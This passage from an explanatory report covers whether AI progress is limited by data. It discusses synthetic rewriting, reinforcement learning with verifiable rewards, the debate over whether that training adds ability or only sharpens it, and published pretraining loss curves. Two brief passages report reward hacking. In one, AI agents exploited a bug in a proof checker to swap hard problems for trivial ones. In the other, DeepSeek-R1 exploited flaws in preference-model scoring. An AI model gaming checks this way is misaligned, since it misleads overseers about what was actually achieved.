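Roberts and colleagues removed this outside help in a second experiment by training the rewriting model on only 5 billion human tokens. They then trained a new model of the same size on those tokens and the rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model had a lower loss than the best model trained on the human text alone. This is the strongest evidence here that rewriting helps a model learn more from the text it already has. Like augmentation, rewriting probably works partly by discouraging memorisation.

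Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained the rewriting model for this purpose. Their method, SynPro, rewards rewrites that are well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model in its current state. When that model stops improving, they retrain the rewriting model and produce a new batch. They gave each model a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of human text:

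| Model size | Human tokens | Score with repetition | Score with SynPro | Score with all-new human text | Gain in effective tokens over repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 5.2-fold |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 3.7-fold |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 3.4-fold |

The rewriting model needed a lot of training to stay faithful to its sources. Before training, its output was faithful only 34.8% of the time when it was asked to turn documents into questions and answers or other task formats. Training raised this to 96.1%. Without the reward for faithfulness, the gain in effective tokens at 400 million parameters fell from 5.2-fold to 2.1-fold.

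SynPro also relied on other models, since its rewriting model began as an existing 1-billion-parameter model and larger models helped to judge its output. Yu and Xiong measured usefulness against a collection of language tasks, which may favour text that resembles tests. If a 3.4-fold gain still held at full scale, training would use up the stock about 1.4 years later at the old growth rate. This is more of a best case than a forecast, because the largest of these models is several hundred times smaller than a leading one.

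### Can today's best answers train the next model?

Rewriting a text adds little to what the source already contains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that computation can take a model further than this. A model that reasons for longer, tries many solutions or runs a search usually gives better answers than its first guess. A developer can train the next model to give those better answers straight away, then let it search again from that higher starting point. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go in this way.

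The argument only works if there is a way to tell which answers are better. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 20% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 30%. In 64 attempts, it will almost certainly find the right answer at least once, and a program that can check answers will pick it out. A developer without such a program might keep the most common answer. More attempts then make the developer more likely to keep the wrong answer, and training on it makes the model repeat the mistake more often.

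Some fields have automatic ways to check results, such as the rules that determine who won a game of Go, tests for programs, and software that checks every step of a formal proof. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from such fields, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and faster ways to multiply matrices. These results make it hard to argue that models can only recombine what people have already written. They are weaker evidence that models can keep improving by training on their own output, since a new proof need not make the next model better at anything else.

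Checks can also fail. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Training on those "proofs" would have taught the next model to cheat. *Agentic Large Language Models* also cites experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic data produced diminishing and eventually negative returns.

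Genewein and colleagues raise a deeper objection themselves. They think it highly improbable that a modern model, trained on the same amount of text but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. This seems right for physics, where somebody had to make the observations that the old theories could not explain, but it is less convincing for mathematics, where a proof needs no new measurements. They conclude that the data shortage may slow progress without stopping it. That is plausible for subjects with reliable checks, such as the proof checker in mathematics, but history, medical advice and short stories have no equivalent.

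### What still has to come from people

A person or an instrument has to record new facts, such as the result of last week's election or the side effects of a new drug, before a model can rewrite them in many forms. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, shows how much a model can learn from a small record. Pleias turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some material from other sources, into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and exercises. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text used far fewer training tokens than Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3, but came within 0.7 points of it on open-ended tests and within 4.7 points on multiple-choice ones. It lagged well behind on tests of broad web knowledge, because the facts it lacked were not in the articles.

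Rewriting, like repetition, adds no new examples of rare cases. If the only page about a disease describes two patients, 32 rewrites of it can't show how a third would differ. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that collapse may be earlier and more severe for languages with little text and for marginalised communities, because much of what concerns them is rare in the data. Average scores can hide such losses. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore tries to forecast when a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen level.

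Text written by models can easily lose variety of voice without anyone noticing. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers rewrote 84 billion tokens of lower-quality web text as textbooks, children's textbooks and blogs. The rewritten text worked about as well as higher-quality web text, but it was 13% shorter, and the developers think it probably left out colloquial content. Pleias specified the type of user, the style and the difficulty for each question because it had found that a single large model produced a narrow range of phrasings even when the instructions varied. SynPro's text was also somewhat more predictable than the human originals, despite the reward for faithfulness.

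Training on rewritten text doesn't always make a model worse at informal language, though. In the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, replacing about a third of the human text with rewrites lowered the loss on a collection of tweets from 2.59 to 2.45 bits per byte. The human text in that experiment came from educational web pages, so it had little slang for rewriting to remove.

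## Can models improve by trial and reward instead of human examples?

A developer who can check answers automatically can collect the good ones as training text, and can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program scores the model's own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely, so nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy.

### One step of training

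Suppose the model is asked how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. The model makes four attempts, each a page of reasoning that ends in a number, and gets 24, 18, 20 and 12. A program compares these with the stored answer and gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning models, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

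A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt gets A = 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of an attempt's tokens if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative, in proportion to the size of A.

A very simple model might have one adjustable number for each of the four answers and pick an answer with probability proportional to e raised to its number. Each answer starts with a 25% probability. If one step adds A/4 to each number, using that answer's own A, the number for 24 rises by 0.43 and the others fall by 0.14, so the probability of answering 24 goes from 25% to 37%. Real steps are much smaller, and in a real model all answers depend on the same parameters, which is why practice on one problem can help with another.

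If two of four attempts are correct, the correct ones get A = +1 and the wrong ones get A = −1. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem and 32 problems per step. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million attempts.

### From AlphaZero to Absolute Zero

AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way several years before ChatGPT appeared, by playing against itself and using the result of each game as the score. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit it with finding new strategies that changed how people play. They also describe AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

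A language model has to be fairly good before it can learn by trial and reward, because random text almost never solves an equation, whereas random play sometimes wins a game with few legal moves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and went straight to reinforcement learning, without first copying worked solutions. Training rewarded only correct results and proper formatting. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

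However, the base model had already been trained on plenty of reasoning, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages in the pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the base model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

R1-Zero also needed a supply of problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own problems. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees part of this and must work out the rest, for example by predicting the output or finding an input that would produce it. Running the program in Python checks that the task is valid and the answer is right.

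The same model sets and solves the tasks, and it earns a reward for each role. If r is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward for setting it is

1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for setting a task that it solves once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. It therefore does best by setting tasks it can only just solve.

A 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.9 points higher on mathematics after training only on coding tasks it had made itself. On mathematics and coding combined, the method scored 1.8 points higher than earlier methods that used tens of thousands of problems prepared by people. Gains grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. All the starting models had been pretrained on human text, so "zero data" describes only this stage of training.

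### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton expect experience from trial and reward to become the main source of progress and to far exceed human data in scale. They argue that imitation alone can't take a system far past people in subjects such as mathematics, because existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has discovered yet. They also think that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. Any fixed method of generating synthetic data would stop helping once the model became too strong to learn from it. A system that learns from its own attempts doesn't have this problem. For example, a chess program that plays itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves.

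Silver and Sutton also object to human judges, because an expert who rates a plan before anyone has tried it will not reward a good idea that the expert doesn't appreciate. They would rather base rewards on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or resting heart rate for a health assistant.

The argument is strongest for subjects where a computer can produce the result of each attempt. In other subjects, the difficulty is how long real results take. If each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts had been a fitness plan that took six weeks to show an effect, trying them one after another would have taken about 600,000 years. A company with millions of users could test many plans at once, but few users would agree to follow the bad ones. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn to predict the consequences of its actions, use those predictions to plan, and correct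 them as real results come in. It would then need fewer real trials, but still enough to show where its predictions were wrong.

They also let people help choose the goal. A user might ask to get fitter, and the system would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results.

### Does training add ability or only sharpen it?

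Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They gave models many attempts at each problem, and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

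pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But its average chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because it no longer solves the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that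 its trained version could.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning behind most of them, and code is hard to get right by chance. Copying a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Researchers have since responded in several studies. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) blame the falling scores on too much practice with problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256. But the extra practice can make the model rely on fewer approaches and so stop solving other problems. In their experiment, going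 from 5 to 20 passes over the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. Early in training, the model began solving some that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. These gains may not all be new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so the base model could probably already solve some of these problems, though rarely.

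Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address the case where a model fails every attempt and so learns nothing. They picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher can add something new, and suggests that a few dozen demonstrations may be enough to do so.

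*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the most convincing reply, which is about long problems. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will get all 30 right about once in 44,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, the model will get all 30 right in 21% of attempts. Every step was within the model's ability from the start, so this is sharpening, but the model can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before.

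It is less clear whether a model can learn an entirely new kind of step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but says it remains uncertain whether they can learn completely new ones. Studies of models' internal workings give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

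New mathematics is a better test of what matters in practice. Nobody had written down the fluid-flow proof or the faster matrix multiplication methods that Genewein and colleagues listed in 2026, so no model could have copied them from its training text. With enough attempts, even a program that typed at random would find them, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so defenders of the sharpening view need more than the claim that a base model would have found them eventually. If a base model would need billions of attempts and a trained system needs a few thousand, calling the difference "only sharpening" seems misleading. These results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, because search and automatic checking can also contribute to them.

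Sharpening therefore looks like a good description of what short training runs do to small models, but a poor guide to the method's limits. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

### What people still supply

Reinforcement learning removes the need for a human-written solution to every problem, but people still provide many of the problems and much of what is used to check the answers. DeepSeek's training set had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

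Even the automatic checks relied on people's work. Contest websites don't publish all the tests they use to judge programs, so DeepSeek had a model write new ones. DeepSeek then checked the new tests by running them on programs that contestants had submitted. It discarded any test that failed a program known to be correct, and kept tests that caught programs known to be wrong.

DeepSeek also went back to using demonstrations for the final R1 model, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Annotators rewrote examples of that reasoning in a natural style, a model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of these examples.

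Finding more tasks is harder than finding more text. Hall (2026) points out in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining could draw on a huge public stock of documents written for other reasons, such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl. No similar stock of tasks exists. A training task needs an environment to act in, a goal, tools and a way to grade the result, and it has to start from the same state every time. Most human work leaves behind nothing that meets these requirements. For example, after someone has calmed an angry customer, the call can't be repeated from the same starting point to try a different approach.

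Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions of their code, describe bugs in writing and write tests. Even there, most of the record is unusable. Hall traces what happened when researchers built SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks taken from 12 public projects:

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Proposed code changes collected | Over 90,000 |
| Accepted changes linked to a reported issue and a test | 11,407 |
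| Tasks that could actually be run | 2,294 |

Only about one change in 40 became a task. OpenAI then hired 93 experienced programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds for unclear instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems. A later audit found faults in about a sixth of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept.

Hall's comparison with manufacturing seems right, but manufacturing can be automated. One recent pipeline, which uses AI agents to install old software and models to judge the results, has produced more than 32,000 runnable tasks in 20 programming languages, 14 times as many as SWE-bench. The tasks are public, so a commons for software may be forming after all. However, public tasks are less useful as tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details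 of the problem for some tasks, so the models had evidently seen those tasks in training.

Outside software, developers can buy tasks. Surge AI's sales catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, offers tasks modelled on real jobs in 30 fields, each with a reference answer by an expert, and exercises based on invoices, medical records and company software. Forum posts on the web are useful to their readers and cost developers nothing to produce, whereas these tasks exist only because someone paid an expert to write them. An open project can't copy a private catalogue as it can the web.

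Recording people at their computers could provide demonstrations more cheaply, since employees would produce them simply by working. A log of clicks, keystrokes and screens shows how someone fills in a tax form or tracks down a missing payment, including the steps that nobody bothers to write down. By Hall's criteria, though, such a log is only part of a task. It may not show what the person was trying to achieve or whether the result was good, and it doesn't let a model start over and try something else. Such recordings are therefore better suited to imitation than to trial and reward, unless a developer also rebuilds the software and adds a way to grade the result. They could also contain customers' details and private messages.

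### Where checking is cheap

Checking an attempt takes almost no effort when a problem has a single known answer or a game has a winner. Testing code is nearly as easy, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Tests can also be slow, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

The way a task is phrased can determine whether its answer can be checked. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training set because it is difficult to judge whether a written proof is correct. AlphaProof could train on proofs because it wrote them in a language that software can verify. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) asks models for examples that show a mathematical claim to be false. Software can check these examples, though they may be hard to find.

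DeepSeek found no dependable automatic check for writing. It used models trained to predict which answers people would prefer, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer training with them encouraged R1 to exploit flaws in their scoring. Law, management and much of medicine have similar problems, since experts often disagree about what a good answer is and an answer's consequences may take years to appear.

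### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

If a model improved only on tasks like the ones it practised, developers would need a new set of tasks and checks for every kind of work. DeepSeek tested R1 before and after its first stage of reinforcement learning, which concentrated on reasoning:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 6.7 | 25.6 |
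| IF-Eval, following precise instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard, harder general requests | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The gains were large in mathematics and code but small or absent elsewhere. DeepSeek raised the last two scores to 87.6 and 92.3 by other means, including more varied examples and rewards based on preferences.

Other experiments found more transfer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one of four fields and tested them in the other three. Scores improved in nine of the twelve combinations. Training on mathematics raised scores in all three other fields, by up to 25.9 points on general questions, but training on database queries did not help with mathematics. In the study of counterexamples, scores also rose on standard mathematics tests that were not part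 of the training. That improvement came from reinforcement learning, not from the earlier stage in which the model imitated examples.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an agent's actions. After 100 training steps, the model had improved by 14.2 points on that task and by 11.8 points on predicting the responses of search tools, which it had not practised. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments behave. But the gains appeared within ten steps, so the model may instead have learned what this unfamiliar kind of task required.

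A model can also learn a method that is correct for its training problems but fails on different ones, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows in a controlled case. Changing the strategy the model learned greatly improved its results on the new problems. The choice of training tasks therefore matters here much as it does in pretraining, where models that saw too few kinds of puzzle memorised them.

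Reinforcement learning can generalise beyond the tasks used in training, but nobody has shown that practice on checkable tasks produces good judgement in work that is hard to check. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which models excel at everything people turn into a training environment but still struggle with real work. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says a model may write far more code than a person without making its user a hundred times more productive, and he sees weak judgement and poor self-checking as the current bottlenecks.

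## Has a shortage of data slowed AI progress so far?

By the end of 2024, some prominent researchers believed that developers had already used most of the text worth training on. If they were right, pretraining loss should have levelled off, because a fixed stock of text limits how low it can go. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models in late 2026 allow a rough check of this prediction.

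### What a shortage would look like

The refitted scaling law gives an idea of what to look for. Take the earlier example of a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and increase the compute tenfold three times:

| Step | Fall in loss with more parameters and more text | Fall in loss with more parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| First tenfold increase | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Second | 0.014 | 0.008 |
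| Third | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Loss falls by less at each step in both columns, so a flattening curve is not enough to show a shortage. For a developer with plenty of text, each step reduces loss by about two thirds as much as the step before, and for a developer with no new text, by less than half as much. The first step reduces loss by nearly the same amount for both, so a shortage would be hard to notice until compute had grown perhaps a hundredfold after the text ran out.

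These are also steps in compute, not in time, so a chart of loss against release dates will flatten if a developer doesn't increase its training compute for two years.

### "Peak data" and GPT-4.5

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so the field had reached "peak data" and pretraining in its existing form would end. He suggested AI agents, synthetic data and extra computation when a model answers as possible successors.

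Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, yet OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 was better at mathematics and science. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers within five months, and many people took the episode as confirmation that further scaling of pretraining would bring little improvement.

### The loss curves

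In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same text, a set of files from its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). As perplexity, that is a fall from an even choice among 2.7 tokens to 2.5 and then 2.1. (Code is much more predictable than prose.)

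The loss fell very unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, on the second, which starts in February 2026.

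"Seven times" is slightly misleading, though, because the first line averages a steep fall with a long plateau. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates those two models a year apart, which would make the recent fall only about twice as fast as the earlier one. If we count from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 instead, the earlier fall was faster. The curve looks like two bursts of progress with a long pause between them, rather than a slow trend that suddenly sped up.

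In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the chart as proof that pretraining never stalled. That reading fits 2026 well, but the loss of OpenAI's released models did stall between 2023 and 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception.

Anthropic published its own curve in December 2026. Kaplan shows the loss of Anthropic's models also falling over time. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Anthropic also released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet in a row with almost the same loss.

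### Why did OpenAI's loss stop falling?

GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that text had not run out. It disappointed people as a product, but it was larger than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier, and it predicted unseen text better. Its loss was about 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o, even though data had supposedly peaked by then.

The plateau may also be partly the result of counting one pretrained model several times. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and o3's is 0.902. OpenAI probably built at least o1 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. If so, the plateau reflects a lack of new pretraining runs more than a lack of progress in them.

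gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, gives a fuller account in reply to METR. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used the computing power it had built up in the meantime for a series of larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for another one.

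gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. Another detail supports it. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 fall only regained ground that OpenAI had already reached with a much more expensive model.

GPT-4.5 is evidence against the peak-data explanation that the attempts to scale up failed because there was no new text to train on. The speed of the recovery is also evidence against it, since the amount of text on the web did not suddenly increase in early 2026. But OpenAI has not published enough to rule this explanation out.

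### Did AI research or better data cause the recovery?

AI systems might themselves have sped up AI research. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the difference. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

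Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR credits AI with too much. The argument uses a simple model of research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling labour, which includes the work of both people and AI, raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.8, while tripling both labour and compute triples the rate. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them, and part of the speed-up then comes from that compute. Accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to under 50%.

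Neither estimate applies well to OpenAI's loss, because both concern a different company and the overall pace of its progress. Also, a model released in February 2026 must have begun training earlier, using research from 2025 or before, when AI agents could do much less. AI assistance is a more plausible explanation for the models released later that year.

Better data could also explain much of the improvement. In a small-scale experiment, Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, credited data with more of the gains than model design. OpenAI's loss on code fell by about 16% between GPT-4o and the model at 0.76, which suggests that something other than scale was involved. By the refitted formula, scaling up a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens could lower its loss on web text by only 3.4%, even with unlimited parameters and text.

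Code may leave more room for improvement because less of it is inherently unpredictable. A developer can also lower the loss on code by training on more code, including programs that a model wrote and a computer tested. Raschka expects some future gains to come from decisions such as how much code to put in the training data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used, how many were synthetic or how many were code, so nobody outside the company can separate these effects.

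### Problems with the measurement

A test on one company's code is weak evidence about whether human writing is running out, because a developer could use up the supply of good prose and its models could still get better at predicting Python.

The choice of test files could also exaggerate the improvement in general prediction. If the code is recent, it probably uses software libraries that didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and later models would predict it better just because their training data are newer. If AI wrote some of the files, later models may also predict those files better because they trained on similar output.

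Another problem could have the opposite effect. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted each character as well as before would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would hide a real improvement. The new tokens could make the plateau look flatter than it was, but they can't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again.

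The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, and a fall of 0.14 seems large for sampling error. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would be much more useful here, because it would show whether OpenAI is getting less from each increase in compute, as we would expect if text were in short supply.

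### GPT-4o and o3

Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning or from letting a model reason before it answers, according to overfeed.news. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in capability, and comparing them helps distinguish pretraining gains from other gains.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has an internal version of it. The table gives both, with loss figures and Anthropic's scores from oaoage's summary of Kaplan's post:

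| Model | Released | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, o3's loss, which was 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, would account for a gain of less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Nearly all of o3's improvement must have come from something other than better prediction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

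The comparison can't support a claim much stronger than "much of it". Reasoning models also use far more computation for each answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that this change came within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning, which makes their effects hard to separate. Equal differences in index score also may not represent equal differences in ability. Still, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to be noise, since their uncertainty ranges on Epoch AI's version of the index don't overlap.

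The table also shows why GPT-4.5 was disappointing. Its 10-point gain would have looked good a year earlier, but o1 had already gained about 15 points without a better pretrained model.

Claude shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The three Sonnet models with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

### The capability index sped up while loss stood still

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If a shortage of data had slowed AI as a whole, that rise should have slowed too. The score went from about 127 that month to 154 in November 2025, while OpenAI's loss was mostly flat. METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete also began rising 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

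Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on conditions like these. If that is right, the faster progress is real but concentrated in the kinds of work that developers train for.

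The acceleration also came at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) split the index by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which would have reached Anthropic later. METR's competing explanation is that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

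The difference in timing is also a problem for explanations based on data. All the large developers draw on the same public web, so if its exhaustion were driving events, they should have run into trouble at about the same time. (They do have different private data and licensing deals, so the timing need not match exactly.)

### Was data ever the main limit?

Data shortages do not seem to have slowed progress in pretraining up to 2025. GPT-4.5 lowered the loss when OpenAI spent more on it, gw's account explains the plateau without any shortage, and the largest published training sets are still far smaller than the estimated stock of usable text. Computing power, engineering and the cost of running large models may have mattered more. However, OpenAI's dataset sizes are secret, so it remains possible that GPT-4.5 might have achieved even more with more good text.

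Others think that data did become scarce and that developers found substitutes for it. Sutskever predicted something close to this, and synthetic data and longer reasoning are now standard. The strongest evidence is o3, which improved a great deal with almost no change in pretraining loss. But reinforcement learning cannot explain the fall in loss in 2026, because OpenAI measures loss before that stage. Synthetic text in the pretraining data could explain it. The K2 Team's recipe shows how large a share of the data such text can be, but OpenAI has not said how much it uses.

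Data could still become the main limit later, as the forecast of 2028 implies, and the loss curves are consistent with this. If OpenAI's training sets are about as large as DeepSeek's, at 33 trillion tokens, reaching the estimated stock of 300 trillion would take nine times as much text and, under the compute-optimal rule, about 80 times as much compute. Once the stock was used up, the first tenfold increase in compute would still lower the loss almost as much as it would with new text.

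## What do systems learn from purchases, payments and clicks?

Several banks, card networks and social platforms now train foundation models on their detailed records of what people do. The method used for text needs few changes, because an account history is also a sequence in which earlier items help to predict the next one.

### Turning payments into a customer profile

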